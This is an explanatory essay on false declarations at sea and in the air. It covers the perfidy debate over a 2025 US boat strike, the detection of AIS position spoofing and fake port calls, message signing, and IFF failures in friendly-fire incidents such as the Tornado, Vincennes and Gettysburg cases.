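On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs, killing 11 people. In January 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the attacking aircraft was not painted in a classic military style and carried its weapons inside the fuselage. But its transponder was broadcasting a military tail number. In *Let's Talk About The Mysterious "Civilian-Style" Plane*, Trevithick (2026) collects these reports and notes that nobody has publicly identified the aircraft.

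According to Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026), officials told the newspaper that the plane had no visible military markings and flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it. Several legal experts thought the people on board probably had no equipment to receive the transponder signal. If so, they could judge the aircraft only by its appearance, even though the signal truthfully identified it to anyone with the right receiver.

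Human Rights Watch denies that there was an armed conflict and regards the strike as an extrajudicial execution. It argues that even if this was a war, as the administration holds, using a plane disguised as civilian would violate the ban on perfidy. However, a conflict with criminal gangs would not be a war between states, and Henderson and colleagues know of no rule requiring markings on military aircraft in such conflicts. The ban on perfidy still applies in them as customary law, according to the ICRC's account in *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*.

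In *Perfidious planes?*, Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, replies that a civilian appearance isn't enough for perfidy. The attackers must have specifically intended to make the people on the boat believe that legal protection applied, and then to betray that belief. He argues that an aircraft trying to pass as civilian would be unlikely to broadcast a military identity that smugglers or the Venezuelan air force might pick up. He also cites an earlier *Times* report that the people on the boat had turned around after spotting a military aircraft stalking them. He adds that the crew might have mistaken the plane for one of the traffickers' own, which would have had no legal protection. He sees no motive for deception, because the boat couldn't threaten or outrun the aircraft.

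Dunlap's best evidence is the report that the boat turned around, since people who recognize an aircraft as military have not mistaken it for a protected one. The transponder is weaker evidence of intent. Pilots also use transponders to avoid collisions and to identify themselves to their own side, so a crew could leave one on and still count on the paint to deceive people in a small boat. The Pentagon told lawmakers that the unit with this aircraft could be ready soonest, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. If that is true, nobody chose the paint to deceive. The public evidence does not prove the charge of perfidy, and key details remain classified.

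Acquitting the crew of perfidy would not make the strike lawful. If there was no armed conflict, the killings need some other legal justification, regardless of how the aircraft was painted. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) reports that the campaign had killed 227 civilians a year after it began.

### Does the ban deter anyone?

Prosecutions are rare. In an undated guide, the Case Matrix Network, which collects material on international criminal law, found no international case law on treacherous killing or wounding in wars between states. It cites a national case from 1972, in which Nigeria's Supreme Court held that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations. In 1947 an American military court tried the German officer Otto Skorzeny and others over the use of American uniforms in the Battle of the Bulge, and acquitted them all.

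The closest case to the strait is the bombing of the USS Cole. In October 2000 two men in a small boat approached the destroyer in the harbour at Aden, gave friendly waves, and set off explosives that killed 17 American sailors. In 2011 US prosecutors charged Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, the alleged organizer, with perfidy among other crimes. More than a decade later the case had still not gone to trial, and lawyers were arguing partly about whether an armed conflict existed in 2000. The two bombers died in the explosion, so no court could have punished them.

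Other attackers have ignored the ban with similar indifference to punishment. *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* describes two attacks from 2011. In Taji, Iraq, a suicide bomber disguised as a civilian blew up a truck, and a second bomber attacked from among the people who had come to help the injured. In Afghanistan, a bomber used an ambulance to get into a police checkpoint and killed six people. Guards usually let ambulances through, so the second attack also shows that people still had some trust in the emblem.

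Governments have tolerated perfidy when they liked the result. In 2008 Colombian forces freed hostages from the FARC guerrillas by using a white helicopter and posing as a humanitarian organization. They captured two guerrillas and killed nobody, and foreign governments largely accepted the operation. It did not violate the ban on perfidy as the United States reads it, because that reading does not cover capture. But the operation gave real aid workers arriving in a white helicopter more reason to fear that the guerrillas would shoot. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the present law fails in its purpose of stopping such abuse from eroding protection.

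None of these cases measures deterrence, because an officer who decides against painting a red cross on an ammunition truck leaves no record. Armies have reasons besides prosecution to obey the ban. They want the enemy to spare their wounded, and an army whose rules forbid perfidy can punish a soldier long before an international court gets involved. A group that sends suicide bombers has much less to lose by breaking the rule.

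How much the captain should trust a relief boat's message therefore depends on which enemy she faces. In the first section's strait, there are 900 honest boats and 100 hostile ones, and half of the hostile boats would lie if there were no ban. She could then be about 94.7 per cent confident that a message was true. Suppose the ban stops every lie by an enemy navy and none by suicide bombers. If the navy sends 80 of the hostile boats and the bombers send 20, only 10 lies remain and her confidence rises to 98.9 per cent. If the bombers send 80 and the navy 20, 40 lies remain and her confidence rises only to 95.7 per cent.

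## Can false declarations be caught? Ship tracking

The ban on perfidy deters only people who expect to be caught and punished. Merchant shipping is a good place to study how often that happens, because large ships have to declare their identity and position throughout a voyage, and insurers, oil traders and sanctions officials all have reasons to check.

### What a ship broadcasts

International rules require AIS on all passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons, as Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues explain in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026). Warships are exempt, though many use it in crowded waters. A ship under way sends a report by VHF radio every two to ten seconds. Other ships plot these reports on their electronic charts to help avoid collisions. Shore stations and satellites also collect them for analysts who may be thousands of miles away.

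The ship's satellite-navigation receiver supplies its position, speed and course. Someone programs an identity number, called the MMSI, into the equipment. The crew types in the destination, the expected arrival time and the draught, which is how deep the hull sits in the water. Draught roughly indicates how much cargo is aboard.

Typed entries are unreliable even when nobody means to deceive. European governments and shipping bodies looked at 2,115 arrivals in Rotterdam and found only 37 per cent of the ships had entered the port's standard code. The rest used more than 30 other versions. Their proposal, the Maritime Safety Committee's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), would have crews choose from lists, but its timetable puts final approval in 2030.

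In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, some ships leaving the Strait of Hormuz gave their destination as "China Owner and All Crew". In *The Strait Becomes a Digital Minefield*, Khan reads this as a plea to attackers not to shoot. The message alone can't show who owns a ship, because a ship with an American owner could have typed the same words just as easily.

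AIS doesn't verify identity either. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) points out that any AIS set can transmit under any ship's MMSI. A cheap programmable radio can do the same. In *Authenticating AIS and VDES* (2026), from IALA, the international body for buoys and lighthouses, the engineer Gareth Wimpenny describes faking GPS and AIS messages from a kitchen table.

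### Five ways for the map to be wrong

A misleading picture on the chart can have five quite different causes. Someone with a radar would find different things in each case:

| What happened | Is the crew lying? | What radar finds at the reported position |
|---|---|---|
| The crew falsifies the ship's position | Yes | Nothing |
| The ship uses another ship's identity | Yes | A ship, but not the one named |
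| An outsider invents a ship | There is no crew | Nothing |
| Someone feeds the ship false satellite-navigation signals | No | Nothing |
| The crew switches AIS off | No, it is silent | No position to check, though radar may find an unnamed ship |

Three of these leave empty sea where AIS shows a ship, but a crew is lying in only one of them.

Interference with satellite navigation causes the most confusion. A jammer drowns the satellite signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position. A spoofer imitates the satellites, so the receiver calculates a wrong position, which AIS then broadcasts even though nobody aboard has lied. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* describes supertankers that seemed to circle over dry land in March 2026. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the magazine that an experienced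 crew soon realizes its own position is wrong and can steer by radar and eye. But the crew also sees false positions for hundreds of ships nearby. In the Red Sea, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and stayed there for more than five weeks.

Invented ships may just be pranks. Seatrade Maritime News' *The rise of AIS 'trolling' in the Strait of Hormuz* lists contacts called Jersey Devil 404 and Dead Wallet Crew, and nobody has credibly claimed responsibility for them.

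Ships that stop transmitting cause the opposite error, an undercount. On 12 April 2026, JMIC (2026), a naval centre that advises merchant ships, reported that four vessels had passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 24 hours, compared with about 138 a day historically. It warned that AIS-based counts miss ships that have switched AIS off or lost it to interference.

### Telling a liar from a victim

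Raymaker and colleagues looked at each ship's neighbours to separate deliberate falsification from interference. They had AIS reports from more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software predicted each ship's next position by assuming it would hold its speed and heading. It then flagged reports that were more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, on land, or possible only at a speed above 60 knots. The software recorded an episode if it flagged at least 70 per cent of a ship's reports over half an hour.

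Next, the researchers looked for places where many ships' reported positions had jumped at once. A spoofer strong enough to fool one receiver usually fools every receiver nearby, whereas a lying crew changes only its own ship's reported position. The researchers found 31 zones of shared disturbance and judged the evidence of spoofing strong in 22, of which outside reports supported 13. The typical zone contained ships from 30 flag states, which makes a conspiracy among their owners unlikely. One zone was in the Red Sea, where in January 2025 ships' reported positions jumped onto the same false line of latitude that the *MSC Antonia* later showed before it ran aground. Another appeared in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the war.

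If only one ship's reported position jumps, its equipment may be faulty, or another ship may be using the same identification number. But some of these ships were on American, European or British sanctions lists. The tanker *Hyperion* appeared to be inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions, so its crew was probably responsible. The study estimates that between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships were likely falsifying their positions. The lower figure includes only ships with a sustained episode of implausible reports, while the upper one includes any ship with at least one such report.

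Switching AIS off would be easier than faking a position, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign, and even a sanctioned tanker needs some of them to do business with it. The false position is meant for distant officials, traders and insurers who rely on the data feed, not for people nearby, who can see the ship.

A careful liar can pass this test, because the study's rules don't flag a false track that moves at 12 knots and stays in deep water, or a shift of 3 kilometres. The researchers therefore treat their results as a lower bound.

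Comparing a ship with its neighbours also fails when all their reported positions are jumping. Khan's company, the ship-tracking firm Pole Star Global, followed 3,396 vessels around the Strait of Hormuz from 5 March 2026 and found suspicious position anomalies on 231, about one in 15. Later that month, in a news report republished by MEXC, Khan put the figure at as many as 250 of the 2,500 ships in the region, or one in ten, including ships that had switched off their transponders. Windward's *Iran War Exposes AIS Gaps and the Need for Multi-Source Intelligence* counted more than 1,100 ships affected by interference in the war's first 24 hours. The totals differ so much because the companies were counting different things, and none of them measures how many ships deliberately sent false positions.

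Khan accuses one tanker of intentional manipulation because its track showed it travelling at 102 knots. This is weak evidence, because an impossible speed shows that the position is wrong but not who caused the error. Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) reports that in May about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently doing nearly 50 knots, and a dozen others showed more than 100 knots near the Omani border. An analyst thought the likely cause was electronic defences that the Gulf states had switched on against Iranian missiles and drones. Such widespread interference also gives a crew that is lying about its position a plausible excuse.

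### Port calls that never happened

The chief analyst of IUMI, the international union of marine insurers, counted more than 900 falsified voyages to the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair between January 2025 and July 2026 (Huesmann, 2026, *A new level of spoofed calls in Persian Gulf*). The ships' tracks showed them sailing normally to the port and apparently loading there, while the ships were somewhere else, most likely carrying sanctioned cargo. Smugglers in the area blend Iranian crude with Iraqi oil and export it with Iraqi papers, so a recorded visit to an Iraqi port helps to pass off a cargo as Iraqi.

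Before March 2026, there were between 45 and 78 false calls a month, about 45 per cent of all reported calls. Then Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed and began attacking ships. Tanker traffic almost stopped, and only six false calls appeared in March. Huesmann argues that a false track can go unnoticed only among real ships. The closure may also have left smugglers with fewer cargoes to disguise. From April, false calls rose again to between 20 and 26 a month, and their share of reported traffic rose to 57 per cent.

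Huesmann's numbers suggest that deceptive traffic fell by less than honest traffic, although he concludes that it doesn't fall when honest traffic does. They imply roughly 55 to 95 real calls a month before the war and 15 to 20 after it. As honest ships left, real calls fell by about three-quarters while false calls fell by more than half, so the share of false calls rose. Huesmann doesn't explain how he identified the false calls, so his count may miss the most convincing fakes or include some ships whose reported positions were shifted by interference.

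### What an unflagged report is worth

Suppose an insurer runs every reported call at Khor al Zubair through a check that catches 90 per cent of false reports and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones. With 45 per cent of reports false, 1,000 reports contain 550 true and 450 false. The check passes about 522 of the true reports and 45 of the false ones, so an unflagged report is true about 92 per cent of the time, up from 55 per cent before the check.

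The same check gives very different results where lying is more or less common:

| Share of reports that are false | Unflagged reports that are true | Flagged reports that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 15% |
| 45% | 92% | 94% |
| 57% | 88% | 96% |

At a port where only one report in a hundred is false, most flagged ships are honest, and they would lose their cover if an insurer cancelled it after every flag. Raymaker and colleagues avoided this by using much stricter rules for flagging ships. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, their software typically flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand, but only because it ignored anything subtle.

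A second check would help if it relied on different evidence. Running another equally accurate check on the unflagged reports at Khor al Zubair would raise the share that are true from 92 to 99 per cent. This assumes that fakes that pass the first check are no more likely than other fakes to pass the second. Two programs that both detect odd movements would miss the same fake track if it were smooth, so the second check should use direct observation of the sea.

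### The tanker *Danube*

Analysts can check a ship's declared position using satellites that carry synthetic aperture radar. These satellites send radio pulses towards the sea and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A steel hull shows up as a bright mark. An analyst takes the ship's AIS position at the moment the satellite passed over and looks there for a mark of the right size. The European Sentinel-1 satellites reliably show ships more than 50 metres long.

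*DANUBE*, Douglas's account for the tracking company Starboard, compares one tanker's AIS reports with a satellite image. On 2 February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the 180-metre *Ocean Guardian*, whose operator had used it and another tanker for at least 30 shipments from Iran in 2025. On 3 February the *Ocean Guardian* entered the Persian Gulf, having reported a reduced draught, which suggested that it had unloaded. A Sentinel-1 image from 4 February showed that the ship wasn't where its AIS placed it.

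From 5 February to 12 March, AIS showed the ship sitting still in the northern Gulf, while radar images placed it elsewhere. On 20 February it became the *Danube*, and its declared flag changed from Panama, which removes sanctioned ships from its register, to Guinea. On 12 and 13 March its reported draught rose from 7.5 to 10.5 metres, as it would if the tanker had taken on cargo, but AIS had never shown it alongside anything that could have loaded it. The ship entered the Strait of Hormuz on 14 March and moved south at a speed that Douglas associates with areas of heavy GPS jamming, so the last part of the track may have been false for reasons the crew didn't control.

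The evidence against the *Danube* is strong because the clues are independent. Jamming could explain the strange run through the strait, but not the five weeks the ship spent at one spot or the change in its draught.

However, none of this stopped the voyage. The first radar image to expose the ship was taken more than five weeks before it left the Gulf, apparently loaded. Better satellites make detection more likely but don't raise the penalty. The *Danube* was already under sanctions, so after another detection its owner might only have to change its name and flag again. If that costs $1 million and the voyage earns $3 million, the owner profits from lying even if it is always detected.

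An owner with mortgaged ships, a European insurer and regular customers has far more to lose, so detection probably does deter such owners. Ships that have already lost their respectable partners seem harder to deter. Analysts identified more than 900 false voyages at Khor al Zubair, and the false voyages continued. Some buyers of cheap oil may not want to know the truth, and a plausible track gives them an excuse not to check.

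### Warships that were never there

In 2020 and 2021, someone forged AIS tracks for warships from different navies. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts discovered the forgeries. They had first seen the technique in simulated yacht races, whose organizers fed imaginary boats into a public tracking site. The yachts looked real, except that shore antennas appeared to be receiving their signals from hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, when such antennas usually reach about 60 miles at most.

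In February 2021, ship-tracking data showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false. The analysts noticed an unusual pattern in the messages behind these tracks, searched their worldwide records for it, and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European.

To test the pattern, they compared the tracks of 15 ships from seven countries with satellite images. The images showed a ship at the reported position wherever that ship's messages lacked the pattern, and no ship wherever they had it. One false track put the 283-metre British aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* off Ireland with five other warships, but that day's image showed none of them.

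Many of the forgeries could have caused trouble between governments. Some showed warships from NATO and its allies in waters that Russia controls or claims, and others showed Russian ships in Ukrainian and Polish waters. On 18 and 19 June 2021, the British destroyer HMS *Defender* was docked in Odessa, in view of a live webcam, while AIS showed it sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Four days later, the *Defender* did pass through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path.

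The *Defender* broadcast its true position during that passage. Global Fishing Watch argues that silence would have been riskier, because a forger could then have shown the ship closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively. This is a good argument for declaring, even among opponents, since a continuous, accurate record makes the sender harder to frame. But the record helps only if people can tell it from a forged one, as a webcam allowed them to do in Odessa.

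Satellites never picked up the suspected false tracks, and a receiver in Poland had supposedly picked up one ship from more than 300 miles away. The forger may have inserted the tracks into the data feeds without any radio transmission, in which case crews at sea would not have seen them. Nobody has established who did it. The next forger could avoid the telltale pattern, and analysts would then have to rely on images and witnesses.

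### Aircraft with borrowed identities

Aircraft transponders have the same weakness. Every aircraft has its own 24-bit address, but the addresses are public and someone can reprogram a transponder to send a different one. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters investigation which found that a large Chinese military drone had broadcast other aircraft's addresses on at least 23 flights since the previous August. It usually appeared as an Ilyushin-62 cargo plane belonging to a sanctioned Belarusian airline. On one flight it first appeared as a British Typhoon fighter and switched to three other aircraft in about 20 minutes.

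Analysts identified the drone partly because it kept the call sign YILO4200, which they linked to the Wing Loong 2, a Chinese drone similar to the American Reaper. It also flew star and hourglass patterns for hours, as a surveillance drone might but a cargo plane would not. On 18 November the real Ilyushin took off near Belarus while the drone was in the air using the Ilyushin's address. Checking for two aircraft with the same address is cheap because it needs only a record of both flights, not radar or satellites, but it fails if the real aircraft stays on the ground.

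The analysts and diplomats who spoke to Reuters doubted that the false addresses would fully deceive air traffic controllers or military radars. They thought China might be testing how to waste an opponent's time in a war over Taiwan. Concealment alone doesn't explain the flights, because China's military usually flies its drones without broadcasting anything, and doing that would have attracted less attention. China's defence ministry did not answer questions about the flights. Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Beijing had earlier accused the US Air Force of impersonating civilian aircraft at least 100 times in one year.

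### Recognizing the radio

A receiver can also examine the radio signal instead of the message's contents. Tiny imperfections in a transmitter's circuits distort its signal in ways its owner can't change by editing the message. Abdul Razak and colleagues recorded AIS signals at the Bosphorus over 13 days. They trained a neural network to tell known ships' transmitters apart, then tested it on traffic from at least ten days later. Their program compares each transmission with stored examples and adds up the evidence over 50 transmissions, which a moving ship sends in about two to eight minutes.

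The program caught 88.8 per cent of unknown transmitters and wrongly flagged 5.3 per cent of known ones, so the check assumed for Khor al Zubair is feasible for at least one kind of false declaration. However, because the signals drift, the first day's alarm threshold would have flagged 20.9 per cent of genuine ships ten days later, so the researchers reset the threshold using recent traffic from known ships.

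They also tested what happens when one known ship uses another's identity. Checking only whether the signal came from a known radio did no better than chance, because the impostor's radio was also known. When the program instead compared the signal with past signals from the ship named in the message, it ranked impostors as more suspicious than genuine ships about 99 per cent of the time.

The trial used one receiver and 31 unknown ships, and it didn't include an attacker who copies another transmitter's imperfections. The method can expose a stolen identity but not a false position, so it would have missed the *Danube*'s false position reports, assuming the ship was using its own radio.

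### What crews should trust instead

BIMCO's *Safe Management of Vessel Transit through the Strait of Hormuz*, which shipping organizations published in May 2026 as advice for crews, warns that attackers have placed false AIS contacts near ships' courses to make the ships turn or change speed. A captain who trusted the chart could therefore turn to avoid a ship that didn't exist and steer where the attacker wanted.

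The guidance gives priority to radar and to what lookouts can see. For avoiding collisions during interference, it instructs crews, "Do not rely on AIS (own-ship or others)". Crews should assume that satellite navigation will be unusable for the whole passage. They should fix their position from the shore at least every six minutes and compare the depth under the ship with the chart. If AIS contacts don't match radar echoes, they should suspect interference.

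Keeping watch by eye and radar takes people, and crews may already be short-handed and exhausted. The guidance recommends a dedicated lookout or radar plotter day and night, and an additional officer where possible. It advises captains to wait if radar or AIS shows more than 60 contacts within 12 nautical miles. Watching can replace AIS for one ship at a time, but no crew can track all the traffic in a crowded strait this way indefinitely.

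The guidance has no fixed rule on whether ships should keep AIS on, since the broadcast may help an attacker find them. If a captain switches it off, the crew should report the ship's position to naval authorities every two hours. The ship then stops broadcasting its position publicly but still reports it to people it has reason to trust. Its navigation lights must stay on throughout, and unlike an AIS message, they show an observer where the ship actually is.

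Radar still can't show who owns the boat behind an echo, which is a job for a signature.

### What a signature would fix

The lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland have built a way to sign AIS messages, which they describe in *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026). The sender transmits an ordinary AIS message, then sends the signature and the time of the original message separately over VDES, a newer maritime data system. The time links the signature to the message and prevents replays. Existing equipment ignores the signature and displays the message as usual.

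In September 2024 the engineers tried this near the port of Felixstowe with a virtual buoy, which exists only on ships' screens. It showed that ships should pass north of a danger. The engineers then acted as the attacker and sent an unsigned message with the same name, number and position, but with the mark for passing to the south. The ship's own display replaced the true mark with the false one, while the test system, which could read signatures, kept the true one.

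Virtual buoys are a sensible place to start signing messages because neither a lookout nor a radar can check them. Only a few lighthouse authorities send them, so a ship needs only a few public keys to verify the signatures. Signing every ship's reports would require keys for the world's fleet and new equipment to read the signatures. IALA has been drafting guidance on the technique.

If every ship did sign, an outsider could invent a warship or borrow a tanker's identity only by stealing a key or persuading someone to issue one. Issuing keys could be a weakness. The *Danube* changed its declared flag within three weeks of the sanctions, and if flag states issued the keys, a ship like it might get a new key from its new registry.

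A signature would not have corrected the *Danube*'s position, because the crew could have signed the false one. It also would not help an honest crew misled by a spoofer, because their ship would broadcast a wrong position with a valid signature. A captain who took the signature as proof of the position would be worse off than one who distrusted AIS altogether. Spoofed ships need better receivers, but replacing them across a fleet is slow and expensive. Humphreys estimates that current receivers are about 15 years out of date.

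If a false track were signed, the ship's owner could not blame a stranger with a programmable radio, but could still blame GPS interference. In the Gulf in 2026, that excuse would have been plausible for hundreds of ships. Investigators would have to show, as Raymaker and colleagues did, that nearby ships had reported normal positions at the time.

Small drones raise the same problems. American rules require most of them to broadcast Remote ID, a radio message that gives an identifier, the drone's position and the location of its pilot or take-off point. The rules don't require a signature, so a prankster with a cheap transmitter can make receivers near an airport show drones that don't exist. The IETF has published a method for signing the broadcasts. If every real drone used it, receivers could discard the fake ones. A registered drone could still sign a false position, and police would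 need a camera or radar to detect it. Signing also doesn't help against a smuggler who builds a drone from parts and leaves out the transmitter.

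## What does a missing reply mean? Friendly fire

A blown fuse can leave an honest pilot's aircraft as silent as the smuggler's drone. Armed forces have had to judge whether silence means a friend or an enemy since the Second World War, and most of their worst mistakes in identification involved people who weren't trying to deceive each other.

### Question and answer

Identification friend or foe (IFF) works by radio. An interrogator on a ship, missile battery or fighter sends a coded question to an unknown aircraft, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. The interrogator checks the answer, and the result appears on an operator's display beside the aircraft's radar echo.

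There are several kinds of question, called modes:

| Mode | What the transponder sends back | Who could send a convincing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short number, usually for the type of mission | Anyone who knows the number |
| 2 | A four-digit number for the particular aircraft or unit | Anyone who knows the number |
| 3 | The four-digit number that civilian air traffic controllers also use | Anyone who knows the number |
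| 4 | A reply whose timing depends on a secret key | Someone with the key |
| 5 | An encrypted reply that also depends on the time of day | Someone with the key |

In Mode 4, the interrogator and the transponder share a secret key, which their owners change regularly. The interrogator sends a scrambled challenge. The transponder uses the challenge and the key to calculate how long to wait before answering. The interrogator does the same calculation and accepts only an answer with the right delay. If there are 16 possible delays, an enemy who guesses will be right about once in 16 attempts, but will pass five different challenges in a row only about once in a million attempts.

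Mode 5, which American and allied forces adopted in place of Mode 4 around 2020, has stronger encryption and can also report the aircraft's identity and position. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the naval blog Station HYPO, a Mode 5 challenge is the last check before an American cruiser fires. The ship sends the challenge automatically, and the missile system will not shoot at anything that answers correctly.

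### How much silence tells a crew

A valid Mode 4 or Mode 5 reply identifies a friend because, unless someone has stolen a key, only friends can produce one. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, but it may also be an airliner, a neutral aircraft, or a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with yesterday's key.

Suppose a ship's radar picks up 1,000 aircraft and missiles over a month, of which 980 are friendly and 20 are hostile. What the crew should conclude from silence depends on how often friends fail to answer:

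| Share of friends that fail to answer | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Chance that a silent contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| 5% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 100% | 980 | 20 | 2% |

The bottom row describes a ship whose own interrogator has broken down. Every contact is silent, so the crew can learn nothing about a contact from its silence. If they don't know about the fault, they may reason as though the top row applied.

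Asking again may not help, because a blown fuse or a wrong key will spoil every answer. Repeating the question is useful when answers go missing at random. If one friendly answer in 20 were lost that way, a friend would miss three in a row only once in 8,000 times. Questioning an aircraft that has just taken off from the ship's own carrier would be more useful. If that aircraft doesn't answer either, the crew should suspect their own equipment.

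A captain may also fire without believing that the contact is probably hostile. Suppose that shooting down a friendly jet would kill its crew of two, while letting a missile through would kill 30 sailors. If only lives count, she should fire whenever the chance of a missile is above about 6 per cent, so she should fire on a silent contact in the middle row even though it is more likely to be friendly. The contact's course, speed and altitude could bring the chance below 6 per cent, but only if someone reads them correctly.

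### Broken transponders and missing codes

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a summary of the official inquiry, explains that the battery had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

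The Tornado's IFF had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the inquiry suspected a loss of power, and that the crew thought the equipment was working normally. They therefore had no reason to warn anyone.

The battery had an IFF problem too. A pilots' forum thread, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)* (2004), reproduces the inquiry's findings. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the battery had no codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq were using. It also had no voice or data link to its battalion headquarters, which may have made it harder to get the codes.

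The inquiry concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely. That conclusion assumes the Tornado might still have been able to answer in Mode 1. If its whole transponder had lost power, the battery would have received no answer in any mode, and the codes would have made no difference.

Codes were also part of the problem on 14 April 1994, when two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The helicopters' transponders were sending a Mode 1 code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone. Air Force investigators found that the Army crews didn't know they should use a different code inside it. The lead F-15 pilot also tried Mode 4 and got a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing, and the investigators could not establish why.

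The F-15 pilots then flew past to look. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles!* (2026) recounts that they mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hind gunships. The Black Hawks had American flags painted on them, but their external fuel tanks made their outline more like a Hind's. The crew of an American radar plane had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but didn't warn the fighters. The wrong code and an unexplained Mode 4 failure had left the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight.

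### Answers that crews misread or never saw

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner's transponder was working and sending a civilian Mode 3 number. According to *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges*, a history of friendly-fire incidents on the air-defence blog Norsk Luftvern, the ship also picked up a military Mode 2 signal, almost certainly from an Iranian F-14 on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The crew attributed the signal to the airliner, which had just left the same airport.

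The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed the mistake to an operator who had pointed the IFF reader at the area around the airport and probably left it there as the airliner flew away. The ship's recordings showed no Mode 2 reply from the airliner. The failure was therefore in how people used and read the equipment, but the equipment made the mistake easier because it let an operator read one aircraft's code while thinking about another.

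The correct Mode 3 number could not have proved by itself that the airliner was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft used Mode 3 too. The ship's radar provided better evidence, since it showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending to attack. They also drew the wrong conclusion from the lack of reply to their radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

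Thirty-six years later, on 22 December 2024, another American cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, fired on two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* hours after American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile hit it. Another missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

According to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF system sometimes left old data on the screen and sometimes didn't show Mode 5 replies at all. The people on duty that night didn't know about the problem. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that they believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets appeared on their system as "unknown". The investigators blamed an "expectation and false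 belief" that IFF and Link 16, a network for sharing positions, were working properly.

The published findings therefore point to the ship's interrogator and displays, not to the jets' transponders. The automatic lock that Station HYPO describes can stop a crew from firing at an aircraft that has answered, but it can't help if the ship's equipment doesn't register the answer.

Several other things that could have corrected the mistake also failed. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar, and the *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

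The investigators still held the ship's captain responsible, because he had enough other information to know better. But a Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF fault affected ships "across the board", and another put the cost of fixing the combat system's deficiencies at more than $55 million. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames poor training, backup and cohesion and doesn't mention IFF, so someone who read only that would think the failure was entirely human.

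### Fire, or look again?

A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) gives the immediate cause of the Tornado's loss in 2003 as a misidentification by a Patriot battery "following its self-defence rules of engagement". It also notes that the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were wide. The inquiry found that the rules weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that met those criteria. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

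Some accounts call the battery "autonomous", and Norsk Luftvern writes that it "engaged autonomously". The inquiry used the word to mean that the battery was operating without its links to headquarters, not that a computer decided to fire.

Eleven days after the Tornado's loss, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. According to Norsk Luftvern, one battery classified the jet as a ballistic missile, and a second then made the same mistake. The command centre treated the second report as confirmation. But the two batteries had the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

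In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Mode 4 had performed very poorly during the war and estimated that there had been about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If only 1 per cent of those flights had failed to answer, there would have been 40 unanswered challenges to friendly aircraft for every one to a missile. A battery would have needed very good evidence of some other kind before firing.

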